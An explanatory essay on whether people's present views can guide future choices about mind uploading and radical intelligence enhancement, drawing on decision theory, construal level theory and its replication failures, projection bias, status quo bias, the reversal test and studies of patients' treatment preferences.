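# Preference change under radical options: whether present judgements can guide choices about uploading and intelligence augmentation

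## The argument and its terms

A radical option is a technological choice that would greatly change a person's capacities, body or mind. Examples are uploading, which would move a mind from a brain to a computer, and a very large increase in intelligence. Neither is possible today, but people already hold views about both, and those views can influence which technologies researchers pursue and governments fund or forbid. People who later face the choice may see it differently, and so may those who have gone through with it. Ethicists and decision theorists disagree about how much today's views should count given these possible differences.

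Suppose Ruth, aged thirty, answers a survey that asks whether she would let a clinic scan her brain, destroying it in the process, and run the result on a computer. She ticks "never". Fifty years later, when her memory is failing, a clinic makes her that offer. Her brother and most of her friends have already accepted it. They ring her up, remember the holidays they took together, and complain about the same things as before. She accepts, and a year later she says it was the best decision of her life.

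Ruth has judged one option from three positions. At thirty she was an observer, someone who judges a radical option without having to choose whether to take it. At eighty she was a chooser, someone who has been offered the option and must accept or refuse it. Afterwards she is a changed person, someone who has taken the option and looks back on it. Outside the example, these will mostly be different people. Today's survey respondents may all die before anyone offers an upload, and those who get the offer may be richer, older or more unusual than average. Using one person simplifies things because nobody can attribute the disagreement to differences in taste between people.

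### Uploading, enhancement and preference change

Uploading means copying the functional organisation of a person's brain into a computer that then runs it. Functional organisation is, roughly, how the parts connect and how each responds to its inputs. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares this to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works. Similarly, engineers might copy a brain while understanding only its lowest-level parts.

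*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes three forms of uploading. In destructive uploading, which Ruth's clinic used, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until none of the original brain is left. Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain and leave it intact.

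This raises the questions of whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers leans towards thinking it would be conscious, but is unsure whether it would be the same person if the procedure destroys the brain. The answer about identity determines who the changed person is. If destructive uploading is a kind of death, the being who praises the decision a year later is a copy, and the endorsement is not Ruth's.

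Radical enhancement is the philosopher Nicholas Agar's term for raising significant abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. Blackford (2021) adopts this definition in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar opposes radical enhancement but accepts moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to existing human limits. His markers for those limits include Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Blackford notes that a drug enabling someone to run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would fall in a grey area, whereas a device enabling someone to run like a cheetah would plainly count as radical.

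The third term, fundamental preference change, comes from decision theory and means a change in what a person wants for its own sake. Other preferences change only because the person learns which option will give her what she already wanted. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. She now prefers the left ticket, but she wanted a winning ticket all along. Information can also cause a fundamental change. In another of their examples, an outgoing person gets a letter about the death of someone close and loses the taste for company, though the letter gives no reason to think parties are worse than before.

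Ruth's reversal could be of either kind. Perhaps she always wanted to go on living and learned that uploading was a way to do it, or perhaps she used to care about having a living body and stopped caring. Some economists would resist the second description. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that people's underlying wants stay the same when their tastes appear to change. On their account, a heroin addict goes on wanting the same underlying good, euphoria, while the cost of producing it rises. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that even if some behaviour can be modelled with stable preferences, that model may not be the right explanation of it.

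Decision theorists usually evaluate risky choices by expected utility. A utility is a number representing how much a person wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On the standard view, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose that applying to a university and getting in is worth 20 to someone, that applying and failing is worth −10, that not applying is worth 0, and that the chance of admission is 40 per cent. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so she should apply. This calculation uses one set of utilities throughout. If an option would change what the chooser wants, she has two sets, one from before the change and one from after, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

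### Earlier statements of the problem

The physicist J. D. Bernal made most of the argument in 1929, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He imagined people who replace most of their bodies with machinery and move into space, and conceded that from the standpoint of the present this must look like a pointless occupation. But he asked, in effect, whether an educated Athenian would have thought modern civilisation a worthy culmination of his own efforts. People seek the near future they want, and getting it alters them: "becoming different we desire something new". Bernal gives no reason, however, to think the Athenian would have been wrong to judge modern civilisation unworthy.

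Bernal also saw that the people who changed might not be typical. Scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the population, would alter themselves, which would in effect separate them from everyone else. Most people, given peace and plenty, might be content to let them go. Unaltered humans might end up in a "human zoo" managed so well that they did not know they were in one. Bernal gave this outcome, or something like it, about an even chance. He admitted that the scientists of his own day would be the first to be shocked at the idea of abandoning most of mankind, but he thought their discoveries might force them into positions they would never have chosen.

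According to Blackford, English-speaking philosophers showed little interest in the subject before the 1980s. Glover (1984) had almost nothing to draw on in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, which he later describes in *Genetic Ethics and Neuroethics* as the first book by a philosopher on the ethics of choosing people's genes. Glover frames the difficulty as a clash between an internal and an external perspective. A way of life is "internally adequate" when the people who live it find it worthwhile and prefer it to every alternative they know of, but it can still look futile from outside. His example is a Sisyphus whose designers have made him want to roll stones, and who rolls them contentedly for ever.

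Glover feared two mistakes. A society might accept new techniques one at a time, each for a definite gain, and end up with a world that nobody would have chosen if they had seen it whole. Or it might ban all of them because of a revulsion it could not explain, and deprive later generations of things they would have valued greatly.

Blackford puts the problem in its most direct form. Radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people later judge the decision to enhance. Someone could therefore choose wrongly by her own lights and still be glad afterwards, a point he takes from Agar and connects with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experience. The same can happen to a country. Its citizens may come to welcome the results of a policy they would have rejected had they foreseen them, because the policy itself gave them new standards. (His own answer, briefly, is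 to act on present values and go in small steps.)

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument against relying on present judgements goes like this:

1. Everyone who judges radical options today does so as an observer.
2. The people who decide whether to take these options will be choosers, and the people who live with the result will be changed persons.
3. Choosers and changed persons will differ from today's observers in what they face, what they know and what they want, and they may not be a representative sample of humanity.
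4. So their judgements of radical options will often differ from the judgements people make now.
5. Where the two differ, the later judgement is better placed than the present one.
6. So present judgements are poor guides to decisions about radical options.

The first four steps amount to a fairly safe prediction. Step 6 is about what we should do, and it follows from that prediction only if we add step 5, the claim that the later judge has better access to whatever makes the option good or bad, or judges it with less distortion.

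In some cases, easily found, the prediction holds and step 5 fails. Glover imagines genetic engineers who aim for creative people and by mistake produce violent ones. If someone tells these people that they are a mistake and proposes to correct their children, they may well refuse, because they "might like the way they were". We can foresee this disagreement before these people are born, but it gives the engineers no reason to doubt their present dislike of violence.

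Step 5 does hold in some cases. Someone who has only ever seen black-and-white television may want to keep it. If nearly everyone who has had both prefers colour, whichever they own now, and nothing seems to be biasing them, the person who has never seen colour should probably defer to their judgement.

The television case is also Glover's, and it illustrates what he calls the symmetry test. John Stuart Mill had proposed that we compare two pleasures by asking people who know both, but people's present position biases them. Those who have left a farming village for an industrial town may praise the town because they are reluctant to admit a mistake, or praise the village out of nostalgia. Under the symmetry test, there is evidence that one state is better when people with experience of both prefer it whichever state they are in. To compare Switzerland with Austria, for example, we would ask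 people who had emigrated in each direction.

The test is often inconclusive. If each group prefers the place where it now lives, there is no presumption either way. Glover also concedes that the test can never count decisively against a society like the one in *Brave New World*, which shapes its members' preferences to suit their position. The test is also difficult to apply to destructive uploading. Ruth remembers biological life, so in a sense she knows both states, but unless uploads can return to biological bodies, everyone who knows both will be an upload.

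A defender could weaken step 5 to the claim that observers are *no better* placed than choosers. This would make today's judgement one opinion among several, which falls well short of showing that it is a poor guide.

"Guide" also has two meanings, and the argument is much stronger if it means predicting what people will choose than if it means judging what they should choose. If Ruth's "never" was a forecast of her own behaviour, it was wrong, and step 4 is enough to show that such forecasts are unreliable. A company deciding how many clinics to build should ignore her survey answer. But if she meant that uploading is a bad thing to do, her uploading fifty years later doesn't settle whether she was right.

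We also cannot use the argument to reject present judgement altogether. Glover says that when we decide what to do for future people, there is "no total escape from our own viewpoint", and that a decision to give weight to attitudes we do not share is itself part of our own system of values. Anyone who accepts step 5 does so by present standards, and so trusts at least some of them.

### Divergence in both directions

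Ruth rejected uploading as an observer and accepted it as a chooser. Chalmers expects many people to change their minds in the same way. He predicts that once they have friends and relatives with partly uploaded brains who behave normally, few will seriously think that those friends lack consciousness, and the belief that gradual uploading kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". He is probably right about the psychology, but this gives little support to step 5. A perfect functional copy would behave normally whether or not it was conscious, so Ruth's brother would have sounded the same on the phone in either case. Hanson similarly says that a working copy of a brain will show every outward sign of feeling, because the original did, and that this will be enough to persuade many people. Chalmers separately argues that uploads would be conscious because it would be odd for experience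 to fade while behaviour stayed the same, but observers can already consider that argument now.

People may also refuse what observers expect them to welcome. Chalmers is most inclined to think that a person survives destructive uploading, but he says he would still hesitate to undergo it. He also cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. In that survey, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies. It is not known how many of the 38 per cent would use the machine. Agar goes further and claims that we would prefer to stay much as we are if we fully understood radical enhancement.

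The argument therefore doesn't favour enthusiasts. Someone who admires uploading in 2026 is as much an observer as someone who is disgusted by it, so if observers' judgements are suspect, both judgements are.

### Where the divergence comes from

Ruth's change of mind could have several causes, and step 5 is far more plausible for some of them than for others.

One possible reason her answer changed is distance. At thirty she was ticking a box and gave up nothing by saying "never", but by eighty she had a failing memory and an appointment. Another is that she predicted wrongly. She may have wanted the same things throughout but mistakenly pictured life as an upload as cold and lonely. She may have had no way of avoiding some of her mistakes, because people can only come to know some experiences by having them.

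The procedure may also change what Ruth wants. If it does, her later approval of the procedure is partly a result of having undergone it.

Two further causes affect whole populations. Selection can shift average opinion without changing anyone's mind. If only people who approve of uploading do it, and uploads then multiply faster than everyone else, approval will become more common. Social standards may also change. By the time Ruth gets her offer, refusing may seem as eccentric as refusing to own a telephone, and she may have absorbed that attitude without examining it.

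If the young Ruth was only mistaken about the facts, she should defer to the old Ruth. But if the procedure made the old Ruth easy to please, her gratitude is about as informative as the contentment of Glover's Sisyphus.

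## Judging an option from a distance and facing it

Ruth could have changed her answer about uploading without changing what she cared about. People often weigh the same considerations differently once they actually face an option, and psychologists have a theory about why.

### Construal level theory

According to construal level theory, which the psychologists Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal* in 2003, people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. A construal is a mental picture of an event. A high-level construal includes only the few features that give the event its point, while a low-level construal adds incidental detail. For example, a guest may think of a friend's wedding as a celebration of two people's love when it is a year away, but think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before.

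*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four kinds of distance from the self in the here and now, which are time, space, social distance and how hypothetical something is. For someone who answers a survey today, uploading is decades away and may never happen.

According to the theory, preferences also depend more on the value of an option's abstract features when the option is far off, and more on the value of its details when it is close. Trope and Liberman's example is "helping another person", which sounds better than giving a dollar to a homeless person in a New York subway late at night, although the two can be the same act. The act should therefore look more attractive a year ahead than when the moment comes. Cheating should look worse from a distance, because "cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers. So distance can make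 an option look better or worse, depending on whether its abstract features are more appealing than its details. If Ruth thought of uploading at thirty as giving up her body, and at eighty as being able to follow a conversation again, the theory would explain her reversal.

In the best-known experiment, from 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to pick one of two descriptions for each. Locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing these things next year picked more of the descriptions that gave a purpose.

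In other experiments, on preferences, Trope and Liberman offered people a choice between a radio with good sound but a poor clock and one with poor sound but a good clock. The preference for good sound, a radio's main purpose, was stronger when the choice concerned the distant future. They also had people choose between a dull task with an interesting filler in the breaks and an interesting task with a dull filler. People strongly preferred the interesting main task for a session several weeks away, but much less strongly for one about to start.

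In one of the 1998 studies, students made a real choice between academic assignments that varied in interest and difficulty. They gave relatively more weight to interest when the assignment was far off and to difficulty when it was close.

### How well the theory has held up

The original experiments were small, and large replications have mostly failed to support them. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For distance in time, the 1998 study had found a d of 0.92. The replication found 0.08, which means that people who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. For distance in space, d fell from 0.55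 to 0.04. For likelihood, the replication found a d of 0.03.

Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect (d = −0.27). People picked more abstract descriptions for someone like themselves than for someone unlike them. But the abstract descriptions also sound nicer, and people may be kinder when describing someone like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how nice the descriptions sounded, the effect disappeared.

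Defenders of the theory blame flaws in the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, objects that many participants were inattentive or answered in a non-native language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that some manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also presents a reanalysis and a new study, both of which show an effect of time. The original data partly answer some of these complaints. About 17 per cent of participants failed a comprehension check, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects varied by language. Still, the effect of time may well be real. Another large preregistered study, using the same kind of questionnaire to compare one day ahead with one year ahead, found a d of 0.28.

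Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly. Distance might change choices by some other route, so their result doesn't refute the experiments on radios and assignments. But the evidence on the wider literature is also discouraging. Researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies for *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a conference in June 2025. They used samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 of the studies failed to replicate. The four studies in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* are closer to our subject. They found no systematic effect of temporal distance, although earlier work had reported that people judge distant wrongs more harshly.

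An effect this small can't explain how someone gets from "never" to signing a consent form. But the people in most of these experiments were imagining both the near event and the distant one, whereas Ruth, at eighty, had an appointment at the clinic.

*Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, by Danziger, Montal and Barkan, is a better source on observers and choosers. Its six studies compared people who gave advice with people who made the choice themselves, when an ideal conflicted with a practical consideration. The advisers were more idealistic. Danziger and colleagues explain this by construal level, but a simpler possibility is that advisers don't have to live with the consequences. At thirty, Ruth was in effect advising her eighty-year-old self as she would a stranger.

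### Hanson's case against distant values

The economist Robin Hanson turned construal level theory into an argument about how to think about the future. Hanson, in *Beware Far Values*, starts from the claim that people give basic values much more weight relative to practical constraints when they think about distant things. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. In near choices, such as what to eat for lunch, people strike about the right balance between values and practicalities.
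2. In far choices, they give values much more weight.
3. There is no good reason to think that values matter more in far choices.
4. So people give values too much weight in far choices.

He adds that the errors are worst when everyone shares the same value. If some people care most about freedom and others about crime, their mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone agrees that medicine is important, they buy too much of it. He also points out that someone deciding whether she would like a new task at work has many details to consider, and far more when deciding whether she would like a particular distant future.

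In debates about uploading, "freedom from the body" and "human dignity" are both far values, meaning abstract values that people use to judge an option from a distance. Neither addresses practical details such as what a clinic charges, who owns the computer or what happens when the company fails.

The first premise is the weakest. Hanson's readers pointed out in the comments that his near choices were all trivial, and listed others in which people regularly neglect what they care about most. People become addicted, put off opening a retirement account to which their employer would contribute, get drunk the night before an exam, and drive home drunk. Someone offered a bribe may forget his principles. People even press the snooze button, one of Hanson's own examples, again and again against their better judgement.

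One reply in the thread was that such people may be putting some basic values ahead of others, rather than neglecting values for practicalities. The drunk student values company and pleasure, which are also basic values. That may rescue the first premise as Hanson worded it, but it gives us no reason to trust the chooser. If being close to an option makes us give more weight to whatever is pleasant or frightening right now, near judgement is distorted in its own way.

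People also act as though they trust their distant judgement more when they sign up for payroll deductions or hand a friend their car keys before the first drink. Ruth at thirty could likewise have signed a document forbidding her older self to upload, but the comparison with the car keys works only if she expected her judgement at eighty to be impaired. If she expected to be better informed by then, the document would let her less informed judgement overrule her better informed one.

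Another reader questioned the third premise, arguing that it makes sense to rely on values for distant questions because the practical details are hard to predict, while people know their values fairly well at any distance. I think this is right, but it doesn't justify Ruth's confidence in saying "never". Someone who can't predict the details has a reason to say "probably not" instead.

In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, Hanson himself lists findings that don't fit the idea that distance makes people idealistic. For instance, people give more help to one particular person in need than to a large group. They also make more indulgent choices for others than for themselves, which fits poorly with the example of the idealistic advisers. He explains these findings by saying that nearness isn't the only thing that affects idealism.

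*You Don't Rule The World* suggests another reason people talk about values when the subject is large or remote, which is that doing so shows loyalty to like-minded people. If Ruth ticked "never" to show what sort of person she was, her answer wasn't a forecast, so it shouldn't be counted as a failed one.

### What people say and what they do

Medicine offers more direct evidence, because doctors can put the same question to people who face a treatment and people who don't. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) gave a questionnaire to patients with newly diagnosed solid tumours at a London teaching hospital. Of the 106 patients referred for possible chemotherapy, 100 completed the questionnaire, as did 100 matched controls without cancer, 315 cancer doctors, and groups of general practitioners and cancer nurses. Respondents read a description of an intensive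 treatment with severe side effects and said how much benefit would make it worthwhile.

The typical patient would accept the treatment for a 1 per cent chance of cure, whereas the typical control wanted a 50 per cent chance. For three extra months of life, 42 per cent of patients would accept it, compared with 10 per cent of controls, 6 per cent of medical oncologists and none of the radiotherapists. The nurses' answers were much closer to the controls' than to the patients'. The doctors and nurses saw the effects of chemotherapy every day, so ignorance of it doesn't fully explain the healthy people's reluctance.

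The study has limits as evidence about Ruth. It compared different people, and patients who wanted no treatment may never have reached the unit. The patients were also answering a questionnaire about an imaginary treatment, although they faced a real decision about chemotherapy.

People who have already had chemotherapy may be less keen on it. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) reports interviews with 81 such people. Only 22 per cent would choose it over supportive care for three extra months of life, though 68 per cent would choose it if it substantially relieved their symptoms without prolonging life. The scenarios differed from those in the London study, so we can't attribute the gap between 42 and 22 per cent to experience alone.

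The gap runs the other way with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease that usually appears in middle age. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting it. In the 1980s researchers developed a test that could show whether people at risk were likely to develop the disease, though no treatment could slow it at the time. In surveys from around then, a majority of people at risk, often about two thirds, said they would take the test, but most didn't. Creighton and colleagues (2003), in *Predictive, Pre-natal and Diagnostic Genetic Testing for Huntington's Disease*, put uptake in Canada at about 18 per cent.

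This comparison is imperfect because some people who didn't take the test may have been putting it off, and the surveys may have attracted people who were already interested. But these problems probably don't explain all of the drop from two thirds to less than a fifth.

So facing the choice made people more willing to accept a drastic treatment and less willing to take a test. Hanson's argument can explain both results after the fact. From a distance, a healthy person thinks about a dignified death, but a patient facing the choice thinks about three more months. Similarly, a person at risk thinks from a distance that knowledge is good, but close up she thinks about telling her children. Because the argument can explain a shift in either direction, it doesn't help predict which way preferences about uploading would shift. People in both situations may instead choose whatever preserves hope,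 by accepting the chemotherapy and avoiding the test. If so, a dying person might accept an upload that a healthy person would refuse, and a healthy person might keep putting off an enhancement she had always said she wanted.

### Status quo bias

Observers may also reject radical options because of status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for the way things already are. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, found a clear case among Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply and others a cheaper one with more power cuts. Asked to choose among several combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second chose what they already had. Only about 6 per cent of each group chose what the other group had. Glover's symmetry test is inconclusive when each group prefers what it already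 has.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect the bias in debates about enhancement. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they consider someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test has these steps:

1. Ask whether lowering intelligence would also be bad.
2. If the answer is yes, point out that this makes the present level at least a local best, since moving a little in either direction would make things worse.
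3. Ask for a reason to believe that.
4. If the person can't give one, suspect status quo bias.

One possible answer at the third step is that evolution settled on the best level. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction in ancestral conditions, when a larger brain needed scarce calories and made birth more dangerous. Those drawbacks matter less now, and reproductive success is not the same as a good life.

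A critic might also say that the present level of intelligence isn't the best one, but that moving away from it would be disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test addresses this objection. Suppose that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, and that a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before. Anyone who would refuse to poison the water to keep intelligence where it was seems to accept that the higher level is better, or at least not worse. They then need some other reason to reject the therapy when there is no chemical.

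The test is much less effective against opponents of radical change. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so he doesn't claim that the present level is best and can easily pass the first version. He objects only to going very far beyond that level. Preferring a middle range isn't suspicious in itself, since a room can be too cold at zero degrees and too hot at 60. Bostrom and Ord could still ask him why the best range should end so close to existing human limits, but he would have a particular argument in reply, and the test can't assess that argument.

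Uploading poses a different difficulty because, unlike intelligence, it doesn't come in degrees. The closest equivalent to a reversal is to imagine that people had always lived as uploads and ask whether they would choose to move into bodies that age.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard ran a similar experiment about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, and philosophers have often taken this to show that we care about reality as well as how our lives feel. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), De Brigard told students that they had already been plugged into such a machine by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to leave.

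He varied what he told them about their real lives. When he told them nothing, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Even when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half chose to stay. By comparison, Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84 per cent of students rejected the machine in a version of the original scenario.

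If people cared about reality as much as the usual answer suggests, most of the students in Monaco's case should have left. De Brigard concludes that people may be reluctant to plug in largely because they don't want to leave the life they have. His groups were small, though, and the result can be interpreted another way. A student who leaves the machine loses everyone she has ever known. That loss matters even if the people were simulated, and wanting to avoid it need not be a bias.

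Status quo bias can affect both the observer and the chooser, so we can't use it to decide which of them to trust. At thirty, Ruth knew only biological life, and the bias favoured staying as she was. By the time she was eighty, most of her friends had uploaded, so refusing had become unusual. A year later, being an upload was her status quo, and she may have defended it out of the same bias that had once led her to reject it.

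### What observers now say

Most people who have been asked about radical enhancement are against it, but their answers depend heavily on what it is for. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Pew Research Center, 2022) reported a survey of 10,260 American adults about computer chip implants in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and the rest weren't sure. For themselves, 78 per cent would not want such an implant and 20 per cent would. Yet 64 per cent favoured using implants to treat age-related mental decline. Someone could consistently hold all of these majority views at thirty and seek an implant to treat mental decline at eighty.

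The main evidence on uploading comes from the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues. In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), they ran four studies in which a total of 952 participants read about a scientist transferring a mind out of a human brain. People who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, or who cared more about purity, condemned the transfer more strongly. Those who knew more science fiction were more approving. In *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), Laakasuo and colleagues found that people higher in Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends, were also more approving.

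These correlations don't show that anyone is wrong, since someone easily disgusted may also have noticed a good reason to object, and a fan of science fiction may have thought about uploading more than most. But neither disgust nor a taste for science fiction has much to do with whether an upload would be conscious or be the same person, which is what Ruth most needs to know. If these traits account for much of the disagreement, people's answers are weak evidence about whether uploading is a good idea.

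The answers are more useful for predicting politics in the near future. Voters and legislators are observers too, and someone who thinks brain implants would be bad for society may support a ban long before anyone offers her an implant.

This evidence gives little indication of how many people would accept. In the chemotherapy study, those facing the decision were about four times as likely as the controls to accept treatment for three extra months. With Huntington's disease, uptake was little more than a quarter of stated interest. Applying the first ratio to Pew's 20 per cent gives more than 80 per cent, and applying the second gives about 5 per cent. Neither figure is a forecast, but there is currently no good reason to prefer one to the other.

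Researchers could narrow this range by asking people closer to the decision. People newly diagnosed with dementia would be better placed than the general public to say what Ruth might do at eighty, though they too would be answering about a hypothetical clinic.

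## Predicting life after the change

Someone newly diagnosed with dementia would be closer to Ruth's decision than most survey respondents, but she would still have to predict how she would feel living as an upload. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and it can go wrong even when the forecaster has the facts. Suppose the clinic gives Ruth an accurate account of an upload's day, including what she will see and do and how often her brother will ring. She still has to judge how much she would like that life, and she can judge only by her present tastes.

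### Projection bias

In 2003 the economists Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, gave a formula for one such error. Projection bias is the tendency to predict one's future preferences as closer to one's present ones than they will be. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change, on this account, but underestimate how far. The simplest version of the model is:

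predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

A "state" is whatever determines a person's tastes, such as how hungry she is or how used she is to an illness. Both utilities are for the same option, and only the tastes differ. The number *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change.

Suppose Ruth is thirty and considering uploading. Life as an upload would be worth 12 to her by the tastes she would have as an upload, but only 2 by her present tastes. If a, the weight her prediction gives to her present tastes, is 0.6, she will predict a value of 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. If her present life is worth 8 to her, she will decline to upload, even though she would have valued life as an upload at 12. More facts about uploads won't help her unless they also lower a.

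Loewenstein and colleagues draw much of their evidence from small, everyday choices. In one experiment, by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time when they could expect to be either hungry or full. Some chose when they were hungry and others just after lunch. Among those who were hungry and expected to be hungry again, 78 per cent picked something like a Mars bar over fruit, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full and expected to be full again. The figure was 42 per cent for hungry people who expected to be full, and 56 per cent for full people who expected to be hungry. If we treat these percentages as rough stand-ins for utilities, a, the weight people give their present tastes when predicting their future ones, is about 0.3 for the hungry people and 0.4 for the full ones, even though all of them had a lifetime's experience of getting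 hungry.

People make a similar error when they try to judge someone in a different position. In another experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39, even though the experimenters rewarded accuracy. Each group's guess was a little over halfway from its own price to the other group's. The owners were no better at this than the buyers, even though they had been without a mug minutes earlier.

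People sometimes mispredict even the direction in which their feelings will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to their rule that people get the direction right, because people expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

The formula also assumes that Ruth has a definite present preference to project. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, point out that people often construct preferences on the spot. When a professor offered students a poetry reading, those first asked whether they would pay $10 to attend were more positive about it than those first asked whether they would attend if paid $10. The 2 in Ruth's example might have been a 5 if the survey had been worded differently. McCoy and Ullman add that a big change usually alters a person's surroundings, and that people pay too little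 attention to surroundings when they predict behaviour. At thirty, Ruth may have pictured herself alone in a machine, when most of her friends would be there too.

The model treats the utility in the future state as the true one. That is reasonable for snacks, since a snack eaten next week should suit next week's appetite. It is less obviously right for uploading, because the procedure itself might give Ruth her taste for being an upload. She would still be wrong to predict 6, but correcting her forecast would not by itself give her a reason to go ahead.

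### Change over a decade

Ruth's survey answer had to hold for fifty years, and people's tastes change over that time even if no clinic alters them. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied how much of this change people foresee. They questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main studies, some people reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers then compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30.

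People expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the past ten. This held for personality, basic values such as success and security, and favourites such as music and food. The gap in values and favourites was smaller among older people but remained among those over fifty. In a separate study of 170 people, one group would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

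Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves and didn't measure actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked this against a separate American survey, which had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The two tests correlated at 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the French sample, present personality correlated at 0.51 with remembered personality and at 0.65 with predicted personality. So people's memories seemed about right and their predictions too stable. However, people answer a little differently from day to day, which lowers the correlation between tests taken a decade apart but doesn't affect a prediction made in the same sitting. Real change may therefore have been smaller than 0.52 implies, in which case people also exaggerate how much they have changed in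 the past.

A gap between predicted and actual change can also be a statistical artefact. Someone may think she is equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less. Her best single guess is then her present score, even though she expects to move by a point. If researchers average the size of the change across thousands of people like her, ignoring direction, they will find a predicted change of zero and an actual change of one, although nobody made a mistake.

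One follow-up study partly answers this. Its 1,163 participants simply said how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. The results on favourites are more vulnerable. Someone who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of keeping each of five favourites will answer "the same" five times, even though she expects to lose two. Participants chose among four answers, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two. The standardised effect was 0.19 with two answers and 0.06 with four.

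Researchers have since tested predictions about life satisfaction by following the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared how 2,390 Americans expected to rate their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the ratings they gave nine years later. About 36 per cent had expected too little change, 26 per cent had expected too much, and the rest were accurate. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from the same survey and concluded that people do tend to underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change.

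*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) explains that the two sides were measuring different things. Regardless of direction, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced one of 0.97. When direction was included, people overestimated their improvement by an average of 0.26 points, although those in their seventies expected too much decline. Oleg Urminsky, a researcher at Chicago Booth, likewise prefers to call the error a positivity bias, because people expect to change but think most of the changes will be improvements.

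Ruth at thirty probably underestimated how different she would be at eighty, but a shortfall of 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale is small, and some of it may be noise. These studies also cover ordinary ageing, so they don't measure how well people foresee changes caused by a procedure.

### Life with illness and disability

For sudden and drastic changes, the best evidence comes from studies of illness. Researchers compare how people with a condition and people imagining it rate that condition on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, members of the public predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

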